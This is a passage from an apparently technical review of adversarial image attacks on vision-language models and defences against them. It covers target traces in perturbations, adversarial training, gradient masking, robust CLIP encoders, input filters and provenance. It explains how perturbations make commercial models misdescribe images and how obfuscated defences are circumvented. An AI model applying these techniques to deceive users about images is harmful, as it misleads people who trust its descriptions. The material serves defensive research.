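Earlier evidence of shared perception was more disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict the label a machine would give an adversarial image, but many of the images were visual static or synthetic patterns. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that the agreement was weak and that people seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour. With better controls, the agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' method makes such guessing harder because both pictures come from the same photograph.

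### Faint traces of the target

Perturbations computed on CLIP models often contain features that people can make out. Zhang and colleagues say these can be visible in high-resolution images even at perturbation sizes of 4 or 8 levels, and suggest they may partly explain why the attacks transfer so well. If a perturbation resembles a faint drawing of its target, any model that recognises the target might respond to it, even a model whose weights are very different from the surrogate's.

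To illustrate this, they started from a random image and moved its embedding towards the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of the words. When they asked Grok 4.2 to generate a new picture from it, Grok produced a realistic image of Musk smoking. The traces are probably more visible here than usual, because the attack did not have to preserve an existing photograph.

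Zhang and colleagues did not test their explanation. A direct test would compare perturbations that have the same budget and work equally well on the surrogates, but differ in how clearly people can see the target. The existing evidence is indirect:

- Elsayed and colleagues observed that an altered cat looked less like a dog when they computed the perturbation on fewer networks. Using fewer networks also usually reduces transfer, but this was an informal observation about one picture.
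- In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, the pictures that influenced people more also tended to influence an unseen network more. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29, and larger budgets may have increased both effects.
- Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, use an image generator to blend the target's features gradually into the picture. They report better transfer than earlier attacks, including to GPT-5 and Grok-4, with changes that are harder to notice.

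The last result suggests that perturbations can transfer without obvious traces of the target. A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, in which the perturbation has to contain real features of the target but those features can be hard to see.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that attackers could exploit only with changes nobody would notice, and found no convincing example. People who stream a pirated boxing match have to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed screen. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. An attacker who is free to choose the input can also try ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary images make such errors easier to find.

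Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed in the same paper, arguing that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them and whether many models share them. For example, FGSM reliably finds errors that make up a tiny share of all possible images. Goodfellow also defended research on small perturbations as basic science. The paper as a whole left open the possibility that a realistic case would emerge.

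Zhang and colleagues argue that vision-language models have now created a situation in which attackers need perturbations that people can't see. A person and a model look at the same picture, and the person trusts the model's account of it. An attacker can't put a bag over a drug packet, because the user would see the bag. The user must have no sign that the model is responding to a different picture. Trying ordinary photographs until the model makes a mistake is also less useful, because the attacker needs a particular wrong answer about a particular product or person.

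This is a good reason to care about small perturbations, but they don't have to be invisible. Users normally can't compare the picture with the original, so they may mistake slight noise for poor image quality. Gilmer and colleagues would call such a picture a "non-suspicious" input, which is easier to produce than one indistinguishable from the original. Zhang and colleagues accept that attentive users could detect some of their attacks, but argue that fooling only some users can be enough to sell an inferior product or spread a false story.

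They did not test how many people would notice their altered images. The detection rates of 27.4% at 8 levels and 42% at 16 may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because those participants knew to look for alterations and someone scrolling through a social media feed usually doesn't.

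## Adversarial training and robust image encoders

Users won't reliably notice an altered image, so the model has to resist the perturbation. Adversarial training, the defence with the longest record, trains a model on adversarial examples made against it. The slow L-BFGS search had limited the 2013 experiments, but FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new adversarial examples against the network throughout its training.

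### The mixed loss of 2014

They minimised the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

0.5 J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

If the loss is 0.1 on a clean digit and 3 on the altered one, the combined loss is 1.55. Nearly all of it comes from the altered digit, so training focuses on correcting that mistake.

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The team then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and chose when to stop training based on its error on attacked digits. The larger network's error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, it overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. The 0.782% average was statistically no better than another method's 0.79%.

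Resistance to attack improved far more. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM fooled the network on 17.9% of digits, down from 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. The network's remaining mistakes had an average confidence of 81.4%, so a system couldn't catch them by rejecting uncertain answers. Training on random changes of 0.25 per pixel barely helped, leaving an error rate of 86.2% under attack.

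Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial training to be clearly useful only for networks with a hidden layer. A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't stay constant around each training image and still differ between classes.

The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of digits altered to fool the original network, a slightly higher rate than for digits altered using its own gradient. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so the gradient may have been a poor guide to the network's weaknesses.

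### Networks that learned to spoil the gradient

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet by replacing half of each training batch with altered photographs. A network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs and 88.7% of photographs that FGSM had altered by up to eight levels. The altered photographs were easier to classify because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single step leaves such a regular pattern that the network had learned to infer the label from it.

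Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack took many steps or didn't use the correct label. They found that the 2014 digit network had also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000, far too few to explain its low error rate.

They therefore switched to a one-step attack that targets the least likely class. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 16 levels.

| Attack | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
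|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| One step | 29.5 | 73.9 |
| Many small steps | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The defence appeared to work very well against the attack used in training but gave almost no protection against a stronger one. Kurakin and colleagues thought it would still protect against attackers without access to the network, because perturbations computed in many steps transferred poorly from one network to another.

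*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains why this was too optimistic. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by resisting every perturbation within the budget or by shaping its loss around each image so that the gradient points the attack away from the perturbations that would raise the loss most. Suppose brightening a pixel slightly lowers the loss from 0.10 to 0.09, but brightening it further raises the loss to 5. Darkening it never raises the loss above 0.11. The gradient at the original image favours darkening, so FGSM darkens the pixel and misses the loss of 5. Because the loss on the darkened image is already low, training on it does little to correct the weakness.

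Researchers call this gradient masking. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a many-step attack achieved on an ordinary Inception v3, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The gradient had become less useful to an attacker even though its average size had grown from 0.10 to 0.17.

Adding a random first step to the attack exposed the problem. The modified attack moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, then computed the gradient at the new point and used it for the remaining 8 levels. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was less useful for the first step than a random direction. On the undefended network, two gradient steps did better than the random start, as expected.

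The protection against transferred attacks was also weaker than it seemed. The defended network misclassified 36.3% of images with one-step perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4, more than it did with those computed on the defended network itself.

### Borrowing perturbations from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbations from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. The new network's weights don't affect these perturbations, so it can't learn to weaken them by spoiling its gradient and has to classify the altered images correctly.

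The table gives error rates in percent. The last column shows the error rate under the most damaging of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in the training.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble of three | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
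| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Ensemble training did slightly worse than one-step training in the middle column and better in the last column. An evaluation that used only one-step attacks on the defended network would have favored one-step training, the inferior method.

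The researchers proved that the protection extends to new transferred attacks, provided these are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. The momentum attacks of 2017 were stronger, so they fooled these defended networks much more often than earlier attacks had. An attacker with full access could still defeat the networks by taking many steps.

### Training against the worst case

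Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst perturbation into the training objective itself. They looked for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r of J(θ, x + r, y) ]

where no entry of r may exceed ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, they repeated this procedure:

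1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven steps of PGD, of two levels each.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

If a network's worst-case loss on an image is low, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. PGD only estimates that worst case, however, and nobody can check exhaustively whether it comes close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. It found local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients wouldn't find much higher maxima, but accepted that isolated ones might exist.

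Changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so the weight update in step 3 might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that the weight gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for lowering that loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for networks with ReLU units, or when the attack only approximates the worst perturbation, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

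The CIFAR-10 network's results were as follows.

| Attack, budget 8/255 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 86.0 |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2 |
| FGSM with full access | 56.1 |
| PGD with full access, 20 steps | 45.8 |

Attacks with many steps did more damage than single-step attacks, and attacks with full access to the network did more than attacks transferred from another network, as one would expect when a network's gradients aren't masked. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was 89.3% accurate against the strongest attack at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits. Accuracy fell sharply just beyond that budget.

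Network size mattered a great deal for robustness. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images, but a robust one has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around them, which takes a more complicated boundary. When the team trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they learned the ordinary task without trouble. Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from training on many-step examples on ImageNet and suspected that they needed much larger models.

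Adversarial training also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images by nearly 8 points, from the 95.2% it reached with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues still concluded that secure networks were within reach.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Training against PGD is slow, and many researchers proposed faster defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full access, but seven relied on making the gradient useless. The designers of those seven had built this obstacle into the system, whereas one-step training produces it by accident.

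Some defences clean the image with a function g before classifying it. If g rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves g's output unchanged, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero. But cleaning has to leave the picture looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x. The attacker can therefore run the image through g as usual, then treat g as the identity function when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough to find an adversarial example over many steps.

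Other defences change the image or the network at random, so each gradient differs from the last. To get around this, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A few defences run the image through a long repeated computation, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker avoids computing gradients through this computation by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

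Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under these attacks. The seventh kept 55%, but Athalye and colleagues showed that its underlying idea offers no protection and that flaws in its implementation had stopped the attack. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47%, in line with their claim. The ninth defence, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% at half that budget.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is masking its gradient:

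- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access do better than attacks with full access.
- Some images survive even when the attack may change them without limit.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image must always succeed, because the attacker could replace every image with plain grey. If it fails, the attack is flawed, and its failure when only small changes are allowed doesn't show that the model is robust.

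### Testing with full knowledge of the defence

These failures led the field to expect adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows exactly how the defence works and designs an attack for it. The standard is demanding because a defence fails if even one attack works.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to be designed for a particular defence.

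That makes it hard to compare hundreds of models. As a compromise, the public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every model and restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. Its organisers also welcome adaptive tests by outsiders and want to record the lowest accuracy anyone has measured. A model's score is therefore an upper limit on its true robustness, and later attacks can only lower that score.

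Some defences come with a mathematical proof that covers every attack within a given perturbation budget. LipNeXt networks, for example, limit how far the output can move when the input changes. So far, these defences guarantee much less robustness than adversarial training appears to achieve.

### How far robust classification has come

On CIFAR-10, the standard test still allows changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from about 46% in 2017 to 71% by early 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then raised it to 74%. Ordinary classifiers get almost 100% of the unaltered images right, and robust models have moved closer to that figure. One of the three leading models on the leaderboard in 2021 scored 91.1% on unaltered images and 65.9% under attack, both higher than the 2017 network's scores.

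Progress seems to have slowed since. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, used 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, tested at 8/255. The newest dated from 2024. For ImageNet it found 30 models, tested at only 4/255, which is half the CIFAR-10 budget and a quarter of the budget used in most attacks on commercial models.

Bartoldson and colleagues' method is still recognisably the one from 2014 and 2017. They ran ten PGD steps on every image, so each round of training took about nine times as much compute as usual, and they used a loss called TRADES that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images. The main change is scale. CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce 300 million more. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

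To find out whether scale could finish the job, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the results to

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of images. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Better images lower B and E. More weights and more data shrink the two fractions, but no amount of either removes E.

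The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. That prediction extrapolates to about a billion times the scale of the largest training run, so the exact figure means little. It is still good evidence that scale alone won't close the gap, and the researchers call for more efficient training methods and better architectures.

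They then asked people to classify images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack images would also be about 90%. In the remaining 10%, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people.

A perturbation budget of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the true class of a 32 by 32 pixel image. If people would have correctly classified every image that kept its true class, human accuracy would be 90%. A model with 74% accuracy would then be 16 points below human performance, and the remaining 10 points of its 26% error rate, more than a third of its apparent failures, should not count against it.

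The human study was small, and its result depends on which network the attacker uses. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones. This suggests that even if adversarial training doesn't stop a determined attacker of a multimodal model, it could force the attacker to make changes that people can see.

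### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Training a whole vision-language model against PGD would be very expensive, so most of the work has concentrated on the image encoder.

In 2022, Mao and colleagues proposed fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on adversarially altered ImageNet photographs. Their loss compares the embedding of each altered image with CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, as CLIP does when used as a classifier. The objective is again the min-max formula. Because this training teaches the encoder to separate ImageNet's classes, the encoder may lose details that a multimodal chatbot needs, such as colours, text or the positions of objects.

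Schlarmann, Singh, Croce and Hein removed the labels in *Robust CLIP* (2024). They copied the original encoder f₀ and trained the copy f to minimise

max over r of ‖f(x + r) − f₀(x)‖²

so that an attacked image gets nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the clean one. In the earlier example, an attack moved a photograph's embedding from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), a squared distance of 0.4. If training limits the attack to (0.98, 0.2), the squared distance falls to about 0.04. The image's cosine similarity to the target caption is then 0.75 instead of 0.96, and the correct caption, at 0.98, remains the better match.

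A language model such as LLaVA's has learned to interpret f₀'s embeddings. Because this objective trains f to imitate them, a developer can replace f₀ with f without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues reported that LLaVA resisted attacks far better with their encoder than with the original CLIP. They also reported that it described unaltered images better than with an encoder trained by Mao's method, though somewhat worse than with the original. They attacked the complete model with access to all its weights, so hidden gradients don't explain the improved resistance.

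The main limitation is that the encoders were trained against changes of only 2 and 4 levels, while attacks on commercial models commonly use 8 or 16. A 16-level change, four times the largest used in training, may well fool them. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial images from the start of CLIP's training and again when teaching the language model to follow instructions. It reports better robustness than fine-tuning gives, but the method needs a full training run.

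A public robust encoder also helps attackers, because perturbations transfer well within a family of robust encoders. An attacker who knows that a company uses a particular public encoder, or a closely related one, would presumably compute the perturbation on the public encoder. Commercial companies don't disclose whether they use adversarial training, and the success rates of recent attacks give little sign that they do.

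### Cleaning the image first

A company could also filter each picture before passing it to its model. Jia and colleagues tested six such filters on the commercial models they had attacked at 16/255. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction keeps only 16 brightness values per colour. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and total-variation minimisation smooths small differences between neighbouring pixels. ComDefend and DISCO are networks trained to reconstruct a clean image. The table gives the average success rate over six models, in percent.

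| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 85.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7 | 80.3 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 61.8 |
| Median filter | 34.3 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 58.7 |

The best filter more than halved the older attack's success rate, but the stronger attack still worked on most images. The median filter did nearly as well as DISCO, although it takes only a few lines of code.

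Bit-depth reduction does so little because rounding makes the perturbation coarser without removing it on average. With 16 values per colour, the values are 17 levels apart. A change of 16 levels moves a pixel across a rounding boundary in about 16 cases out of 17, and rounding then turns it into a change of 17. A change of 4 levels disappears in most cases but grows to 17 in the others.

These figures probably overstate how well the filters work. The attacks were not designed to pass through them, and the experience of 2018 suggests that an attacker who put the same filter in front of the surrogate models would do better. An attack also counted as successful only if the description resembled the attacker's target, so an image that failed this test may still have produced a wrong answer. A filter that smooths away perturbations can blur small print too, which matters for a photograph of a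 medicine packet.

### More time to reason

In January 2025, OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reported that letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without any adversarial training, reduced the success rate of many attacks, often towards zero. The paper also noted important exceptions.

Longer reasoning has done little against misperception, however, as the tests of M-Attack on GPT-5 showed. This may be because an altered picture gives the model nothing suspicious to think about, whereas thinking longer about a malicious instruction can help it recognise that it shouldn't obey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if models wrote out their reasoning, users could more easily notice an attack, unless the attacker had asked for a one-sentence answer.

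### Protecting the system around the model

Zhang and colleagues doubt that models will become robust soon. They point out that even a defence that stops 95% of attempts may not be enough against an attacker who can keep trying in private. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Attempts on similar images aren't independent, but a service that limits repeated tests of near-identical images would still make attacks harder.

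One suggestion is to look at the whole system instead of the model alone. Cryptographic provenance would tie a photograph to the camera that took it. The camera signs the image file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel by one level makes the check fail, so the method doesn't depend on how the model processes the image or how small the perturbation is.

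Using signatures to establish a picture's provenance has practical difficulties. Websites resize and compress pictures, which would break a simple signature, so cryptographers are working on proofs that an edited picture came from a signed original through permitted changes only. Most pictures online carry no signature, and a platform that distrusted all of them would reject many legitimate ones. An attacker could also display an altered picture and photograph it with a signing camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in 2016 that some perturbed images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe provenance as a hypothetical solution.

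They expect some attacks to succeed, so they also propose ways to reduce the harm. Platforms could limit how widely a chatbot's verdicts on pictures spread, label them as possibly manipulated, and send corrections to people who saw a false one. Nobody has measured how much harm these steps would prevent, but none of them requires a model that resists adversarial examples.
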